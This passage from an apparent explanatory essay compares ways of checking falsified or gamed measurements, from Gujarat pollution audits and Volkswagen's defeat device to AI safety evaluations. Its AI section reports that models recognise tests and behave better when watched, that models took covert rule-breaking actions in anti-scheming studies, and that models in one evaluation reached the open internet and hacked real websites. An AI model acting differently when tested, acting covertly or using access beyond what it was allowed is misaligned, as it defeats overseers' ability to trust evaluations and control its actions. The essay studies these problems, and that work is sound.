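4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

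Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges' readings ruled out the possibility that the auditors' results clustered just under the limit because plants cleaned their smoke only as much as the law required.

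Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the legal limits was 29 percentage points higher in the old-system auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

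About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Capping the readings of a few extremely dirty plants reduces this difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

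The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits therefore exposed the dirtiest plants to a much greater risk of these penalties than plants slightly over the limit.

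The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

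Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution-control equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300. They call these estimates far from definitive and warn that the effects might fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Random inspections and chosen ones

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment, which doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits officials chose. Officials inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

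Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model the regulator's choices. In their simulations, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model, but the experiment itself showed that the extra random visits achieved little.

Random selection worked better in the first experiment because the colleges were checking whether auditors told the truth. An auditor who couldn't predict which readings the colleges would repeat had to be careful with all of them. An inspector looking for the worst polluters, however, wastes most random visits. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can make 100 visits. Random visits will find about five of them. If officials choose which plants to visit and are right a third of the time, they will find about 33.

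But anyone who generalised from the officials' inspections would conclude that a third of all plants were extreme polluters, when the true share was 5%. A random sample would give roughly the right figure, and could also find polluters whom officials had never suspected. A regulator therefore has good reason to target most of its inspections and pick the rest at random. The right balance depends on how much the officials know. The English hospital regulator had little to gain from targeting, because its risk score was uninformative. Gujarat's officials knew enough to choose better than chance, although Duflo and colleagues found that their information was still poor.

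### Air monitors that report directly to Beijing

In China, local environmental bureaus used to collect air-quality readings and pass them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials, whose promotions depended partly on meeting targets, could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

From 2012 the government connected the monitors to a national network that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The system raised an alert if one station's readings differed too much from its neighbours'. The network was expected to cost more than 2 billion yuan (about $320 million), mostly for equipment to measure pollutants that cities had not reported before. For PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, the instruments and the method stayed the same.

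Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) compared readings from just before and after the switch to automatic instruments at 654 stations in 123 cities in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump at the same time, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Stricter rules on how many hours of data a station needed could not explain the increase either.

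A city might have hidden past underreporting by switching to automatic monitors when its air was usually clean. Greenstone and colleagues therefore looked separately at 84 cities that switched at the government's deadline and found an even larger jump of 57 micrograms. Compared with nearby stations that had not yet switched, reported levels were still roughly a quarter higher 7 to 12 months later.

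The size of the jump varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically clear jump, and in 12 of those it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. The American Economic Association, which published the final version of the study, says in a summary that manipulation was widespread. That seems right, although fewer than half of the 74 cities showed clear evidence of it.

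The pattern across pollutants also suggests deliberate underreporting. PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time, so officials gained most by lowering the reported PM10 level. After the switch, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not clearly change.

Direct reporting made it harder to alter a reading after the instrument had taken it, but officials could still interfere with the air going in. In Xi'an in 2016, local environmental officials stuffed cotton yarn into air samplers. In 2018 a court convicted a group from the northern city of Linfen who had interfered with six stations more than 100 times in about a year by blocking samplers and spraying water. Greenstone and colleagues think such methods may have been less common than selective or false reporting, though nobody knows how many cases went undetected.

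Officials could also improve the readings legally by cleaning the air around the monitors. The economists Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng later found that new monitors led officials to act more often against polluting firms nearby, and that pollution fell. This benefits people who live near a monitor but makes its readings a poorer guide to the rest of the city. Satellites can help expose the difference because they also cover places without monitors.

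### School tests that carry no reward

The sudden jump in China exposed numbers that someone had falsified or selected. School test scores can mislead even when every answer is genuine, because teachers can prepare pupils for one particular test without teaching them much more of the subject. One way to check whether this has happened is to give the same pupils a different test that nobody has prepared them for.

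Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor American school district that had replaced its official test after 1986 with another commercial multiple-choice test. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores are in grade equivalents, where 4.3 means that a pupil did as well as a typical pupil three months into fourth grade.

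| Mathematics test | Year | Official test at the time? | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 1986 | Yes | 4.25 |
| New test | 1987 | Yes | 3.7 |
| New test | 1990 | Yes | 4.3 |
| Old test | 1990 | No | 3.8 |

Official mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered within three years. The recovery was not good evidence that pupils were learning more mathematics, because they scored about four months lower on the old test than pupils had in 1986. The two tests' averages were based on different years. After adjusting for this, Koretz and colleagues found that the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

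The pupils might not have tried as hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a second version of the official test, also with nothing at stake, and these pupils scored within one month of their official results. Practice could have hidden a small drop in scores from lower effort, but probably not a drop of six months. The schools' ethnic mix had hardly changed on average, so it could not explain the overall decline either.

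The evidence for reading was weaker. In 1990 the median school scored four months lower on the old test than in 1986, but about as well as it did on the new one. The mathematics results also do not prove that pupils knew less than in 1986, because teachers had presumably prepared pupils for the old test when it was official, so the 1986 scores were probably inflated too.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that much of it relies on one unidentified district and unidentified tests. The objection is fair, because other researchers can't repeat the study. But the study might not have happened without a promise of secrecy. Many districts refused to take part, and one withdrew a few weeks before testing because its officials feared the political consequences if anyone identified it.

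Texas pupils had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and gives no scores for individual pupils or schools.

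Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for other pupils. Black and Hispanic pupils also appeared to be quickly catching up with white pupils on the state test, while the gains on NAEP were almost equal. Pupils may not try their hardest on NAEP, but that would affect the trend only if their effort changed over time.

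Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than pupils nationally, although less than they gained on the state test. In fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, the other two comparisons, Texas improved about as much as the country. An earlier report from RAND, where Klein's team also worked, had praised Texas's NAEP results. The two reports addressed different questions, and Texas pupils could do better than similar pupils elsewhere while their state test still exaggerated how fast they were improving. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* nevertheless presents the reports as contradictory, and notes that the second appeared two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate.

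NAEP could not show which schools had inflated scores, just as the crime survey in England and Wales could not be used to check individual police stations.

### Catching teachers who changed answers

The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to identify classrooms where teachers had probably cheated. In work published in 2003, they looked for two signs in answer sheets from Chicago's public schools. The first was that a class's scores rose unusually fast in one year and then failed to keep up in the next, when the pupils had a different teacher. The second was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers to a block of difficult questions. A teacher who fills in the same few answers on many sheets leaves this pattern.

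Either sign can have an innocent cause. An excellent teacher can produce large gains, and pupils who learned the same wrong method may make the same mistakes. Both are much less likely to appear in the same class by chance. On this basis, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools let them test the method. A few weeks after the regular exam, more than 100 classes took another version, and teachers had no access to the answer sheets. The sample included classes suspected of cheating, classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, and classes chosen at random. Scores in the suspect classes fell by more than a full grade level on average, while scores in the other two groups held up well.

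The retest separated good teachers from cheats, which discounting every large gain could not have done. It also cost little, because the district screened existing answer sheets and paid to retest only a small number of classes. But the method works best against crude cheating. A teacher who changed a few scattered answers might escape detection, and one who spent the year drilling pupils on the official test would leave no suspicious answers. A second test, like the old one in Koretz's district, would be a better check on such drilling.

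### Volkswagen on the road

Carmakers must show that a new model meets pollution limits. In the standard laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds. This makes the results easy to repeat and compare, but also makes the test easy to recognise.

In 2013 a team from West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat up to 20 times, although both had passed the California regulator's laboratory tests. A BMW generally stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it on the road.

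Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but regulators kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to detect the official test. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, and turned the pollution controls fully on only when it recognised the test. Volkswagen had put it in about 11 million cars worldwide. (AI researchers now worry about a similar problem, evaluation awareness, in which a model can tell that it is being tested.)

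Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during the official test, so any number of honest laboratories could have repeated it and got the same misleading result. The test was highly reliable, but it was valid only if the car behaved the same way on the road, so investigators had to change the conditions. In Gujarat, the auditors were misreporting their results, and the colleges could expose false reports by repeating the same measurements.

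European officials had known since at least 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and they had begun work on a road test before the scandal. New models had to pass the test from September 2017. At first, regulators allowed them 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. In 2020 they cut this to about 114 milligrams for new models, or 1.43 times the limit. The remaining margin allowed for error in the portable instruments.

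The road test also has set rules on speed, temperature and trip length, so a carmaker could still design a car to do well within those conditions. But traffic, hills and weather vary, which makes a test drive harder to recognise than a sequence on rollers. Another European law, in force since September 2020, requires national authorities to test samples of cars already on sale. It also lets the European Commission run its own tests and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car. Carmakers still generally choose and pay the service that tests a new model, as plants did in Gujarat, so these later checks matter more.

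### What the checks cost and how long they lasted

| Check | Cost | Can detect | Can miss | What kept it independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors with repeat readings | About $1,300 per plant, including clean-up equipment | False reports by auditors | Collusion between auditors and those who repeat their readings | Random assignment, central pay and surprise visits |
| Air monitors that report directly | More than 2 billion yuan, mostly for new equipment | Readings that officials alter or leave out | Blocked samplers and pollution far from monitors | A direct link to the central government |
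| School tests without rewards | Testing time for a sample of pupils | Gains limited to the official test | Which schools inflated their scores, if the sample is small | Nobody gained from high scores |
| Answer screening and retests | A computer search and about 100 retests | Teachers who changed many answers | Subtle cheating and narrow teaching | Teachers had no access to the retest's answer sheets |
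| Road tests | Instruments, cars and drivers | Cars that pollute more outside the laboratory | Tricks that also work during the road test | Outsiders could obtain and drive the cars themselves |

None of these checks cost much compared with the activity it covered. The West Virginia study cost less than $100,000, and Volkswagen has since paid more than $30 billion in fines, compensation and other costs. But a regulator that had to test every model would spend far more than the researchers did.

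There is less evidence about how long the checks kept working. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and the study of Chinese monitors followed reported pollution for about a year after the switch. By 2016 some Chinese officials had found a way around the new system. NAEP has remained useful for much longer, probably because it doesn't give individual schools a score to improve. In Koretz's district, the old test became a useful check only after the district had stopped using it to judge schools, and it would probably have become less useful if the district had started judging schools by it again.

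Most of the checks also needed cooperation from someone in authority. Gujarat's regulator allowed the experiment, China's central government wanted more accurate readings from its cities, and the head of Chicago's schools agreed to the retests. A district withdrew from Koretz's study when its officials changed their minds. The researchers in West Virginia did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could hire or borrow one of its cars.

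## Test scores as evidence that AI models are safe, 2023–2026

Unlike carmakers, AI developers still largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release, using tests they choose, run and report on. Since 2023 the largest developers have published safety policies that set out in advance what kinds of results would require them to add safeguards.

### From a test to a safeguard

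The policies began as if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would put particular protections in place before going further. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, helped develop the idea. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. OpenAI's April 2025 version has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development.

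Nobody can observe how much a model would help a terrorist, so developers test how much it helps people with a similar task. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), those with only internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, without its usual safeguards, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable up to 2.8 times and become significant at five times. But each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so at the extremes the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, and released it with filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security against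 theft.

Requiring a filter does not ensure that it stays switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Testing the model's abilities could not have revealed this failure.

The policies have also become less binding. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists revised thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new weapons threshold covers only whether a model could replace scarce human experts, not other ways it might help someone develop weapons. He expects companies to reword a threshold when a model that seems harmless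 crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger even when no threshold applies. That may produce sensible decisions, but outsiders can no longer use the policy to predict what a company will do.

### Saturated tests, leaked questions and adapted set-ups

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. At launch, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

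Saturation is especially a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because they are reassuring only when a model fails them. If a model can't complete a simple version of a research project, it probably can't run a laboratory. But if the model completes every task, the developer learns only that a harder test or another kind of evidence is needed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated by the time of the company's February 2026 risk report.

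Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the models' training data. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed such leaks for several benchmarks in its technical report on GPT-4, and that researchers found similar leaks affecting Meta's Llama 2. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. A leak in a test of dangerous abilities errs on the side of caution, since it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a leak in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests makes the model look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse only those requests.

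A model's score also depends on the set-up around it, such as the instructions, tools and memory it can use. GPT-6.2 Astra earned its 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, so which model looks better depends on which of Astra's scores is used. The standard set-up is the natural choice for comparing models fairly, but the adapted one is more informative for judging danger, since a determined attacker would adapt the set-up too. A low score from a poor set-up could therefore lead a company to conclude wrongly that a model was below its threshold.

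Testers do not always know what their set-up allows models to do. Mowshowitz notes that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

### Models that recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. They scored the answers by the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and human judges scored 0.92.

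Models also sometimes write, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that this happened in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure excludes any cases in which the model recognised the test but did not mention it. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model's behaviour became somewhat worse.

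In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and when the researchers altered this reasoning, they found that such awareness itself reduced covert actions. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

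The size of the error depends on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test:

measured rate = 10% × share of tests that the model does not recognise

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the model behaves no better in real use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it.

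In its August report, Anthropic lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a limitation, but argues that it only partly undermines the company's tests of model behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them much more, especially if a model is dangerous. His objection is strong because a model with harmful aims would have the most reason to behave well in a test. Building tests from real conversations makes them harder to recognise, and developers also monitor models during use, when there may be no test to detect.

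### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for it. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026, it has two conditions:

1. The company observes or expects overall progress in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
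2. AI's contribution to the research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it relied partly on a staff survey for its February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also had reason to distrust such surveys in general. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

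The August report covered the period to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic concluded that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, so the company had not reached the threshold (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

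METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research from August to October. They saw internal test scores, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa report the main figures:

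| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Faster, but less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate from the index, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and might already have crossed its threshold in July. The review considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two", because readers of the public report could not have known how close the private estimate was to two.

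Even so, the index can't show whether the pace has doubled, because the interval around the main estimate includes a twofold increase. It also measures something slightly different from what the policy's threshold describes. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), while the policy refers to overall progress. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping, so progress without that help might have been slower. But the policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate, which could have been higher than METR's average.

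It is also unclear which kind of speed to measure. Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains how this could be consistent with an overall doubling in the pace of progress. If better methods and more computing power each used to provide half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. Finding better methods also requires computing power for experiments. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, and the supply of experiments does not speed up, tripling the pace requires about nine times as much work, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten now that researchers have made the easier discoveries. These figures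 depend heavily on the assumptions, but they show that a staff survey and a capability index can give very different numbers and both be correct.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this figure properly because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence. The company explains in the report that it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. But METR could share only its overall conclusions and descriptions of what Anthropic had removed.

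The auditors in Gujarat became more honest when the plants stopped choosing and paying them. METR did not depend on Anthropic for a fee, but it did depend on the company for access, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier, more limited review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not use that right or remove anything. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) proposes that Congress demand the full METR report. Officials could then examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, if they kept it secret.

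In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic already had. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

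Including expected progress in the threshold is sensible because a company that waits for a clear measurement may be a year late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to this threshold are also getting harder to measure. But an expectation is harder for an outsider to check than a test score. Anthropic could make its decision easier to judge by publishing its forecasts with dates and probabilities, then reporting how they turned out.

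### When papers become cheap to write

Anthropic also reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code the company adds to its products. This share is a poor measure of progress, because AI has made code much cheaper to produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the general problem. The cost of producing measurable work falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking it depends on human time. Output can therefore grow much faster than people's ability to judge its quality.

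For decades universities and funders have roughly measured researchers' work by counting their papers, and the effort of writing a paper limited the count. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, capped each submitter at two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv explained that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

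Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). One month of data is too little to judge the cap, and the total might have risen further without it. But a limit of two doesn't affect people who submit one paper a month, and co-authors can take turns submitting.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried to make authors show that they understood their work. Its rules for the 2027 meeting limit each author to five submissions and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. If three reviewers spend five hours each on a paper, total reviewing time rises from 12,000 hours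 to about 25,000.

The video is a better check than the limit, because a researcher who doesn't understand a proof will find it harder to explain than to submit. An author could still read out an AI-written script, and the conference has not yet reported whether the videos helped reviewers. A group of theory faculty has proposed changing the reward instead, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). They want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, so a researcher would gain little from a fourth. Committees would also test how well the candidate understands the papers.

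Safety reports can also become too long for people to check closely. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages. Companies can use AI to help check such documents, and Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude. Like Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that the company might be managing what it knew it would measure. But Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI systems they review. If they do, agreement between the two is weak evidence, as it was in Vietnam when American advisers agreed with the hamlet chiefs who had informed them.

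### Solving the problems that leaders can see

The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that even accurate tests might make AI more dangerous. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem. Solving it therefore brings the release forward, which leaves less time to work on the problems they can't see.

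Suppose an illegible problem will take five years to solve, and a company will release a powerful system once it has solved the legible ones. At the current pace that will take four years, so the company will release the system one year too early. If more researchers join and solve the legible problems in two years, the release will come three years too early. If they instead persuade leaders that the illegible problem matters, the company will wait the full five years. Dai concludes that making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and that working on already legible problems may even do harm.

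Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists examples. One is that AI could create economies of scale that concentrate power in a few hands. Another is that developers who take safety seriously may find it hard to win a race against those who don't. Neither problem would show up in a test of a single model.

Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back at all. One pointed out that in July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders will release a system anyway, solving a visible problem makes the release safer without making it much earlier. The same reader suggested that the visible problems might be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would draw talented people away from them.

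Dai also considers the AI researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to solve visible problems first to gain the skills for obscure ones. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers might prepare researchers to supervise systems whose answers people can't judge. Another reader thought this technique made hidden problems worse. A third argued that work on a partly understood problem often makes it more legible, so researchers don't have to choose between explaining it and solving it.

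Much as Dai's argument would predict, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 once it had safeguards for a danger its policy named. But the company also dropped its commitment to pause, which weakened the assumption that a visible problem would delay a release. The argument applies best to cautious companies, because the others would not have waited. It is also a reason for testers to state clearly which dangers a test leaves out, since leaders could otherwise take a good score as proof that they have solved a problem, when the test only measures it.

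### Several measures, expiry dates and standing reviews

Gasser and colleagues argue that better benchmarks alone will not help for long, because every measure decays once developers optimise for it. This is a little overstated, since some measures, such as English hospital waiting times, stayed useful as targets. They want overseers to keep examining their own measures as well as the AI systems. They also write that models adapt during an evaluation. A model can change its behaviour when it recognises a test, but the test does not normally retrain it, and most adaptation happens when developers train the next version with the benchmarks in mind. Still, leaks and saturation have ruined enough AI benchmarks to justify taking their proposals seriously.

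One proposal is to use several measures that constrain each other instead of one overall score. To judge hiring software, for example, an overseer would check separately whether it picks good candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it works as well on new kinds of applicants. A single score can hide important differences between AI models, as Anthropic's August report shows. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased model scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, an earlier Claude model, on the company's capability index, a gain equal to about a month of progress. On a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, which matters to anyone worried about automated research, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

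But using many measures is not enough, as the English hospital regulator's risk score showed. Extra tests help most when they fail for different reasons. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss it in the same cases, because the model detects that it is being tested, the figure stays at 20%.

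Someone must also act when the measures disagree. The Hubble Space Telescope, which Gasser and colleagues use as an example of a project without an effective cross-check, was launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror even though two of the contractor's cruder instruments had shown the error. The contractor dismissed their results because it trusted its precision instrument more, and that instrument was faulty.

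The second proposal is that every major benchmark should expire unless someone has recently confirmed that it still works. ARC-AGI-3 supports this, but also shows how hard it is to choose an expiry date. Leading models went from under 1% to at least 70% on it in eight months, so an annual review could have come too late. A rule based on scores, such as requiring a review as soon as any model passes 50%, would have led to an earlier review.

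Replacing a measure makes it harder to follow progress over time, as it did with the grades for Afghan army units. A company could also use an expiry date to drop a test that had begun to give unwelcome results. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while would reduce both problems. The Americans did this for six months when they revised the hamlet ratings in Vietnam. An old test may also become more useful once nobody is trying to do well on it. Scores on the retired school test in Koretz's district, for instance, showed how little of the improvement on the new one carried over.

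The best evidence supports the third proposal, standing reviews by people with different incentives. Repeated inspections probably made English and Welsh police records more accurate. METR's reviews of Anthropic found a miscounted survey answer in one report and an understated estimate in the next. But METR's reviews depended on the company's cooperation. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August one. A standing review would need a fixed schedule and a guarantee that the company could not withdraw the reviewers' right to see the evidence.

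Reviewers would also need to know what happens after release. Gasser and colleagues suggest looking for sudden saturation, leaked questions, and benchmark gains without matching improvements in real use. Reviewers can detect the first two from scores and training data, but the third requires good records of how models perform outside the laboratory. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that methods for collecting such records were still underdeveloped.

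Public reports of AI failures are an imperfect substitute for test scores. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments tended to have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These countries may have had fewer failures, or their officials may have dealt with more of them out of public view. Mandatory reporting could help distinguish these explanations. The EU's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

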